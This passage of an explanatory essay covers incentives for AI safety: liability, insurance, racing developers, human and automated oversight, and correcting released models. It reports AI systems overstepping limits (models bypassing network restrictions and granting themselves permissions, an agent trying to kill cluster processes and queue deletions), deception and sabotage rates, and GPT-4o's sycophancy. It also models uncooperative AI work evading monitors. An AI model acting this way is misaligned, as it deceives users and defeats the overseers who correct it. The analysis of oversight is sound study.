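When the firm bears only a tenth of the harm it causes (λ = 0.1), it saves about $14 million on net by spending $23 million on safety instead of $46 million. Other people lose an extra $81 million. They would pay the firm to be more careful, but they usually don't know they will be harmed until the disaster happens.

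The share can also exceed 1. Waymo lost its freeway business in California over incidents in which, by its account, nobody was hurt. Such a firm spends more on safety than the harm alone would justify. In the table, this wastes only $2 million compared with the best outcome, while a λ of 0.1 wastes $67 million. If the cost of safety rises roughly as the table assumes, a penalty twice the right size wastes much less money than one a tenth of it.

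If one victim in four can prove that the firm was responsible, and compensation covers 40% of the loss, then λ is 0.1. Losing customers raises λ. Underestimating the risk has the same effect as a low λ, because spending depends on λ multiplied by the firm's estimate of p₀. A firm that would pay for all the damage but thinks a disaster is ten times less likely than it is will also spend $23 million. Making developers pay is therefore less useful for new hazards, whose probability nobody knows well.

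A firm's incentive to spend on safety is also limited by its assets. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 10% chance, before any safety spending, of causing a $10 billion disaster. Even if a court holds it liable for the full loss, it can pay at most a tenth, so λ is 0.1 and the figures in the third row apply. If the disaster would cost $100 billion instead, the firm still has only $1 billion to lose, so it spends the same $23 million and the remaining expected harm rises to $1 billion.

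A firm cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, which economists call the *judgment-proof problem*. This is the main reason to doubt that liability can prevent the worst AI disasters, since the larger the disaster, the more the damage exceeds what the firm can lose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of the problem, writing that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company were powerful enough to do civilisation-wide damage first, though they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself.

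### Lawsuits over chatbots

Chatbots fall between cars and social media feeds in how easily a court can trace harm to the product. Conversation logs often survive and show what the chatbot did, but they don't show why someone died. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied this and blamed his "misuse" of the product, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts. λ for harms of this kind will stay low if courts accept that defence, but could rise if they reject it, because many other families have similar claims.

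The number of claims is growing quickly. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations repeat those against Meta. The earlier settlement may have made these suits more attractive by showing that such claims can bring in money. AI developers may also have less legal protection than social media companies had. Section 230, a 1996 American law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot helps create the content itself. For this reason, a Moody's analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* found that the law may be less useful to AI companies.

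Insurers who specialise in AI told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell protection against such liabilities, so they have a reason to give high estimates. The lawsuits concern harms with identifiable victims, so they do little to change incentives where the damage is spread thinly across many people or where nobody can tell which model was involved, as with the fraudulent emails.

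### Insurance and exclusions

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to be safe. A firm that pays the same premium however it behaves has little reason to prevent losses, because the insurer bears them. But if the insurer examines the firm and charges less when the risk is lower, safety saves the firm money before any disaster occurs. Hindustan Times describes insurers that test an AI system in simulations before agreeing to cover it, which amounts to an outside audit.

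In principle, insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem. If a firm with $1 billion in assets had to carry $10 billion of cover, its premiums would be based on the whole loss, so it would act as if λ were 1. But the firm wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for compensation it could otherwise avoid through bankruptcy. A government would have to require such cover, and insurers would have to offer it.

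Insurers do not currently offer enough cover for very large losses caused by AI. Munich Re, a company that mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, which is 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. The chief executive of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told Hindustan Times that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Insurers need data on past losses to set prices, and they have little of it for AI.

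Many insurers are excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Ordinary business policies used to cover such harm because nothing in them ruled it out. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American organisation that writes standard policy wording, published clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer Berkley has a clause that excludes any claim connected with anyone's use of AI.

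These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A large hospital chain that loses its cover will have to pay for an AI system's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to check the system or do without it. A small clinic may be unable to pay, in which case an injured patient gets little and the clinic's λ is low. The number of filings is a poor guide to how many customers have lost their cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* notes that judges interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and some of the definitions of AI are broad enough to include predictive text. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) reports an interview in which John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". A firm that doesn't know what its policy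 covers can't easily work out how much it would gain from making its AI safer.

Investors may not demand more caution, even when they are told about safety problems. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that its models had bypassed restrictions on their network access and granted themselves permissions. Bloomberg Law notes that orders for the shares still reportedly exceeded the supply sixfold. Buyers may have thought the price already accounted for the risk. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, so, like the firm, they have less reason to care about losses beyond the firm's assets.

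### A race between developers

So far the firm has chosen its safety spending without considering its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build a very powerful AI system, where being first is worth a great deal. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

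A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − E, where E is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with E = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with E = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth E times the safety level, so the gain is E × safety level × ε/μ. However, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. The teams have no reason to change course when the gain equals the cost:

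*Safety level = μ/(E·n), up to a maximum of 1*

This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A higher μ increases safety because skill then matters more and teams gain less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what any team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

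| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, E = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, E = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, E = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, E = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it has little other hope of winning. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a close contest. The leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by E, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. These results concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so they are not an argument against letting outsiders check how careful each team is.

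One might expect the teams to be careful because a disaster would hurt the winner too. The model already includes this, since the winner gets 0 instead of 1. It isn't enough, because with E = 1 a team that loses the race also gets 0 and so has nothing to protect by holding back. The result changes if the team that causes a disaster suffers an additional loss, h, which its rivals escape. Repeating the calculation for teams that know nobody's capability gives:

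*Safety level = [μ(1 + h) + n·h] / [n(E + h)], up to a maximum of 1*

With five teams, E = 1 and μ = 2, an extra loss worth half the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 27%, and an extra loss of one and a half times the prize cuts it to zero. Liability could therefore greatly reduce the risk even in a fierce race, provided that someone could collect damages. That would be impossible after a disaster that bankrupts the winner or destroys the courts. The penalty would have to come earlier, when a team takes too few precautions, as when California restricted Waymo before anyone was hurt.

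The model is too simple for its numbers to serve as estimates for real companies. It has a single finish line and no regulator, customers or second chances, and it treats every precaution as something that slows a team down. A participant in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. This is plainly true of ordinary reliability, since few people would pay for a robotaxi that often crashed. It is less clear for rare disasters, because a system could be reliable enough to sell for years and still have a flaw that shows up only once.

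In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) questions whether being first is worth so much. Jackson argues that the benefits of advanced AI would arrive over many years and that accidents would reduce them, so a company or country that manages risk well could overtake one that got advanced AI sooner. Suppose one firm gains $100 million a year from AI and loses $40 million a year to accidents. A more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $10 million a year. The rival's total net gain catches up six years after the first firm started.

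But that result assumes that each firm pays for its own accidents. If each pays only a tenth of the cost, the careful firm needs 66 years to catch up. Jackson compares AI accidents to fires that spread from one careless person to many others, and in such cases the firm responsible pays for little of the damage. His argument gives firms a stronger reason to protect themselves from AI accidents than to avoid causing them. Even self-protection seems uncommon so far. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

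Countries may have better incentives for safety than companies do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country that lets hospitals or airlines adopt unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear energy, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations. Their argument excludes military AI, and it is less convincing for failures that can spread across borders through computer networks.

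### Rules and promises that bind rivals

A company that would like to be more careful may fear losing customers to one that isn't. A rule for the whole industry avoids this problem, and Meta's settlement with the states partly addresses it. About $5.3 billion of the $18 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making their own payments, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). WLRN's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the judge in New Mexico's separate child-safety case declined to order age checks for Meta alone, partly because he thought it unfair to exempt its competitors.

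The European Union's AI Act allows regulators to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can do so when a firm breaks the Act's requirements, without waiting for a disaster, so the fine doesn't depend on what assets the firm has left after one. The fines are still small compared with the possible damage. A firm with €20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of €600 million, which is an expected cost of €60 million if it thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught.

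Voluntary promises are weaker than legally enforceable ones. In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the race model, each team would gain by breaking such a promise while the others kept it. Auditors could still make the accord useful by publishing their findings, which customers, insurers and regulators could act on.

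Competition can weaken a developer's safety commitments, as a change in Anthropic's policy shows. The company had committed to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed that unconditional commitment, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

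This closely resembles the case in which every team knows every team's capabilities and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The reasoning is sound if the rivals really are more dangerous and really would continue. But each competitor can say the same about the others, and then nobody pauses, even if all would prefer that everyone did. An unconditional promise also gave rivals some evidence that at least one competitor would stop. Under the new policy, they have less reason to expect others to match their restraint.

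## Human and automated oversight of deployed systems

A developer that won't pause because it fears its rivals depends more on catching mistakes after deployment. *Oversight* means that people or software check what a deployed system does and can intervene. With *approval*, the system proposes each action and waits for permission. In an *audit*, someone examines a sample of the system's work, often after the work is done. With *continuous monitoring*, a person or program watches the system as it runs and can stop it.

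Oversight prevents a harmful action only if someone or something reviews the action, recognises it as harmful and stops it in time. The chances of these three steps multiply, so if overseers review half of all actions, recognise 80% of the harmful ones they review and stop 90% of those in time, they prevent 36% of the harmful actions. An audit usually comes too late to stop the actions it examines, but it can keep the same fault from recurring.

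The time available to prevent harm depends on the action. Anthropic describes an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as running code or sending messages) that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas an audit the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage.

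Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, consider human approval of every action an extreme form of oversight with only a limited role. It removes much of the benefit of automation, so they expect the person to start approving everything or a less safe competitor to win. They prefer audits, monitoring and methods from safety engineering. A *fail-safe* returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions. A *circuit breaker* stops it when some measure passes a set limit, as on stock exchanges since the "flash crash" of 2010. Designers can also limit an agent's access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible, which gives overseers more time.

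### The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose that a company's reviewers can check 500 actions a day and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see, and that one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the company's AI agents take 1,000 actions a day, one is harmful on average. The reviewers have a 50% chance of seeing it, so they catch 0.4 harmful actions a day and miss 0.6. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten are harmful, but the reviewers still catch only 0.4. They miss 9.6. For N actions a day, as long as N is at least 500:

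*Harmful actions missed = (N − 0.8 × 500) / 1,000*

| Situation | Harmful actions | Reviewers see | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions a day | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 actions a day | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 10,000, and reviewers recognise every harmful action they see | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10,000, with twice as many reviewers | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
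| 10,000, and software picks which 500 to review | 10 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

At high volume, choosing which actions reviewers look at makes a much larger difference than adding reviewers or using better ones. In the last row, the software's 500 selections include, by assumption, nine of the ten harmful actions. The other 491 are harmless, so the reviewers have to stay alert through a long run of false alarms.

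Reviewing a random sample of actions is a poor way to prevent individual harmful actions but a much better way to reveal a recurring fault. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, reviewers who check 500 at random have about a 33% chance of recognising at least one harmful action on a given day, and about a 94% chance over a week. If the harmful actions share a cause, such as a badly worded instruction, the company can then remove that cause. Random review doesn't help with a rare action that does irreparable damage the first time.

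### Automation bias

The 80% in the example may be too high. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This bias may have influenced the officials who declared thousands of English tests invalid after software flagged 97% of recordings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of this kind of reviewing. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked users by default before taking most actions. Users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were harmful.

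Anthropic's test of human approval is more informative because it used commands that nobody should have approved. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

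Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Approving requests probably became a habit, unless the testers who got that far were less careful to begin with. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers had no project to lose, so programmers guarding their own work might do better. The result also isn't a pure measure of automation bias, because the testers may have been bored or may not have understood the commands. A group reviewing the same commands from a human colleague would have helped separate these explanations. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

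In this test, human review added little to the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, testers rejected only six. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16. The commands that got past the classifier therefore also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

An automated check can also achieve a high blocking rate by blocking too much. At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Some of those blocks are probably unnecessary, but a company may accept a few interruptions in return for fewer serious errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

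People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Users may reject many of these plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that they read the plans. A company with limited time for human review might therefore use it for plans and irreversible steps, and have software check routine commands.

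### How users supervise agents

Users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's products from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking for approval each time in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

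Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The reasons for interruptions only partly support that interpretation. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Interrupting for these reasons is different from recognising a dangerous action. Users who interrupt often are at least present, which is necessary for stopping anything, but the data don't measure how many harmful actions they would catch.

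Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but they don't catch mistakes it makes confidently.

Anthropic examined 998,481 *tool calls* (individual actions through which an agent uses other software) by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, but the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications from limited context, and "human involvement" could mean anything from careful review to approval without review.

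These figures are from before August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default on several of its plans. The company says customers who use it produce about 25% more code changes and avoid harmful actions more often. If both claims are right, commercial pressure and safety both favour having people supervise the software that checks each action instead of checking each action themselves.

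### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar change at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting, or "merging", them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly met it in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels.

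The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Much as in the arithmetic above, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
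| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total human effort increased even though the percentages fell. If the shares in the first column apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

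If human review had been preventing many serious faults, more of them would probably have got through, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. Programmers *revert* a change when they undo it after merging, usually because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' shares did not rise after they started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

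This is evidence against the simple account that less human review quickly leads to worse software. Automated reviewers may have found many of the faults that people used to find, or the earlier human reviews may have found few serious ones. AI-written changes also received human scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

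The revert rate can also stay flat while quality falls, because programmers have to notice a fault before they revert the change. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and programmers notice half of the faults, so they revert 1% of changes. If the faulty share rises to 3% but programmers notice only a third of the faults, they still revert 1%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the revert rate does not capture defects, service incidents or code that is hard to maintain, so problems could build up unobserved. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Even at a constant fault rate, tripling the number of changes would roughly triple the number of faults.

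The company was also unusual in that it placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. The fall in human review is a trend at one firm, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI.

Other studies suggest that stretched reviewers are common, although they disagree about how closely people examine AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and that share barely changed over time. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Because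 comments fell for both groups, trust in AI-written code probably doesn't fully explain the decline, although some changes in the second group may have contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Both findings could be true, since some projects may approve changes with little review while others discuss each one at length. However, a study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

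Using AI to help review code may not solve the capacity problem either. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Those who used AI for review still seemed to have difficulties with volume. Interviews suggest that heavy workloads led them to adopt the tools, so the survey can't show that the tools failed to help, but it doesn't support the idea that they remove the problem.

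### Will businesses keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will keep control of AI mainly because of market forces. In their view, poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Businesses will be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but the additional mistakes should discourage them from giving up too much control. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation to strengthen the incentive to keep control.

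The argument is strongest when errors appear quickly and are easy to trace. If an agent sends customers the wrong invoices, they will complain within days, and the business can see what went wrong. It then has a reason to keep a person in charge of invoicing, even if it doesn't care about safety in general.

Companies have less incentive to maintain oversight when the costs of AI failures stay hidden. For example, a company might spend $1 million a year on oversight that prevents $3 million of losses, all of which it would bear. If managers can trace only a quarter of those losses to the AI system, oversight appears to save $750,000, less than it costs, so they cut it. This differs from the externalities discussed earlier because the company harms itself. Making it liable for the whole loss wouldn't help, since it already bears the loss but can't trace most of it to the AI system.

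Epic's sepsis prediction tool overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, which were easy to notice, but the cases it missed were much harder to see. A doctor who receives no alert has no sign that the software has made a mistake, and a patient who deteriorates may simply seem very ill. To find the missed cases, somebody has to compare the tool's output with what happened to all the patients.

The software company that He and colleagues studied gives some support to each side. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the increase in output but not the fall in human review. Managers who looked only at that number would have had no reason to protect review. However, the company replaced much of the human checking with automated checking, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI systems that judge proposed actions as a form of control. If the automated reviewers are as good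 as the people they replaced, the company made a sensible decision. The market argument depends on somebody finding out whether they are, which costs money without adding to output.

### A model of the oversight race

Automated oversight is not fixed at 500 reviews a day, because a company can run more automated overseers as its other AI systems multiply. But the overseers are AI systems too, and adding more does not necessarily help if some of them work against oversight. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this problem for AI labour used to develop further AI.

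The model divides that labour into two pools. *Cooperative* work helps to improve oversight, while *uncooperative* work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct. Each tends to produce successors of the same kind. The model sorts individual pieces of work, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Some uncooperative work arises by accident, when cooperative AI systems or people make mistakes in developing the next generation. EleutherAI calls this *leakage*, with rates L for AI and Lₕ for humans. The rest comes from uncooperative work reproducing itself at a rate k, where k = 1 means that it reproduces as well as cooperative work. Developers intercept a fraction f of both:

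*New uncooperative work = (1 − f) × [L·(1 − u) + Lₕ·h + k·u]*

The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new work, at a speed γ (gamma) that depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones:

*Rate of change of u = γ × (new uncooperative work / all new work − u)*

One unit of time is the period in which AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is roughly seven months at the model's central estimate. Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so h shrinks towards zero.

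The fraction f depends on a contest between monitoring and whatever makes misbehaviour hard to see. Let b stand for the monitoring that covers known but unfixed problems, s for the part that covers fixed ones, and e for the gaps in coverage:

*f = s / (b + s + e)*

*Rate of change of b = new monitoring / all new work − ρ·b − b*

*Rate of change of s = ρ·b − s*

*Rate of change of e = new gaps / all new work − e*

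Here ρ (rho) is the speed at which developers fix known problems. The last term subtracted in each equation accounts for dilution. As the system grows, old monitoring covers a smaller part of it and old gaps matter less. Humans and cooperative AI produce new monitoring. New gaps appear partly because AI development becomes more complicated and partly because uncooperative systems create them.

In the central estimate, u starts at 5%, L and Lₕ are 0.062, and k is 1. Monitors detect half of all misbehaviour and developers have fixed 56% of what the monitors detect, so f is 28%. If human labour becomes negligible and nothing else changes, the part in square brackets is 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 0.109. Developers intercept 28% of this, which leaves 0.078. All new work comes to about 0.98, because in the model developers throw away most of the work they intercept. Uncooperative work is therefore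 about 8% of new work but 5% of the existing pool, so its share rises.

It keeps rising until the two percentages match at about 25%. Under the model's equations, monitors then detect only about a third of misbehaviour, and f has fallen to about 19%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses that threshold about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, if AI labour keeps growing at the assumed rate.

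Several changes, each made alone, would keep the share below 10%:

| Quantity | Central estimate | Needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI (L) | 0.062 | Below about 0.03 |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work (k) | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring, relative to what hinders it | Present effort | About 3 times as effective |
| Speed of fixing known problems (ρ) | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast |

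Monitoring may become more effective if developers spend more on it or if it proves easier than expected. Faster fixing helps only up to a point, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8% of the labour pool uncooperative. If fixing is slightly slower than in the central estimate, the result is a complete takeover of the labour pool.

When EleutherAI drew the uncertain quantities at random from ranges it considered plausible, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases. The modellers chose those ranges with little evidence for several of them, so the result does not mean that the probability of failure in the real world is 65%. They took k = 1 as a starting point because they had no good measurement. They calculated the initial 5% by dividing an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% by an assumed 50% chance of detection. The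 2.5% combines deception that OpenAI detected in ordinary use with sabotage in simulated tasks at Google DeepMind, and neither directly measures effects on future AI systems.

The weakest assumption is that all of this misbehaviour is self-propagating. EleutherAI acknowledges that little of it is today, but expects that to change. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%, well within the safe range. However, results were worse in an exploratory version that allowed for temporary bursts in which uncooperative behaviour spreads more easily. Between 20% and 29% of cases then stayed below the threshold, instead of 35%.

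The model also assumes that leakage stays constant as AI systems become more capable and that cooperative work is never intercepted by mistake, so it omits the harm done by false alarms. It is less reliable when the uncooperative share is large, because uncooperative systems might then actively fight the rest or developers might run out of capacity to suppress them. The 25% is therefore better read as a sign that present efforts could prove inadequate than as a forecast of the actual share.

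EleutherAI checked one of the model's predictions, that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same system. When Anthropic rescored some older systems with newer versions of its tests, their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. This is consistent with the prediction, though the newer tests also used different scenarios and AI graders. If an audit finds no misbehaviour today, that may partly be because it can't yet detect it. EleutherAI recommends keeping old systems and records of their work so that auditors can re-examine them with better tools.

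Observed misbehaviour still gives some warning. In the random cases, the share stayed below 10% in the long run 60% of the time if the observed rate was at or below today's level when AI labour matched human labour, and 29% of the time if it was higher. But for every good path, there was a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely, so a low observed rate can never prove that a system is safe.

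A rising rate is more informative. On the central path, the observed rate of misbehaviour would eventually rise from 2.5% to about 8%. Developers who saw this might spend more on monitoring or slow down, but the model includes neither response.

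## Correction after incidents

EleutherAI's model leaves out what developers might do once they notice that misbehaviour is rising. They could restrict the system, repair it or build the next one differently. Correction requires someone to notice a failure, trace it to a particular system and disclose it to the people it affects. The developer then contains the damage, repairs the fault and changes later systems to prevent a recurrence. The order can vary, since a victim may contain an attack before anyone traces it.

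Delays add up across these steps. Suppose a faulty system harms ten people a day, and its developer takes 20 days to notice the fault, five to trace its cause and two to repair it, so that 270 people are harmed in total. Repairing the fault twice as fast would spare ten of them, while noticing it twice as fast would spare 100.

People can learn from a failure only if it is visible, attributable, survivable and similar to later failures. The sepsis cases that Epic's software missed were not visible. Attribution matters because no developer will fix its model after a fraud if nobody knows which model wrote the email. A failure is survivable if the people and institutions who would correct it can still do so. Similarity matters because a repair that blocks one wording of a dangerous request does little if the next user words it differently.

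### Restricting or withdrawing a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It draws on cybersecurity, where companies plan in advance for attacks that get past their defences. Tests may miss a danger that appears only when a model interacts with real users and other software. Users can also create a new danger, for example by connecting the model to additional tools.

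| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban an account, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from training the model further |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market, or delete it |

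A developer can combine these measures, for instance by withdrawing a model from the public but keeping it running for hospitals on an approved list.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of correction into four stages. During *preparation*, the developer decides which events will trigger a restriction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. During *monitoring and analysis*, the developer watches for those events. During *execution*, it imposes the restriction and alerts customers and regulators. During *recovery and follow-up*, it repairs the model, restores service and investigates the causes. Some restrictions should take effect automatically because a system can fail before people have time to meet and discuss it.

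In one hypothetical case, a model has long been in safe commercial use when its developer raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. The change makes AI agents built on the model practical for the first time. Someone uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and journalists find out. The developer restores a limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit after spending several months identifying the culprits. Testing before release could easily have missed this danger because it came from a later change in how people could use the model.

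Corrections work only while the developer controls access to the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with a copy can keep running it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their proposal.

A model is also harder to withdraw once businesses depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced false information. Few customers had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses came to rely on them, particularly if customers might switch to a competitor. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could cause deaths.

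### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* in a chatbot means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot so sycophantic that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

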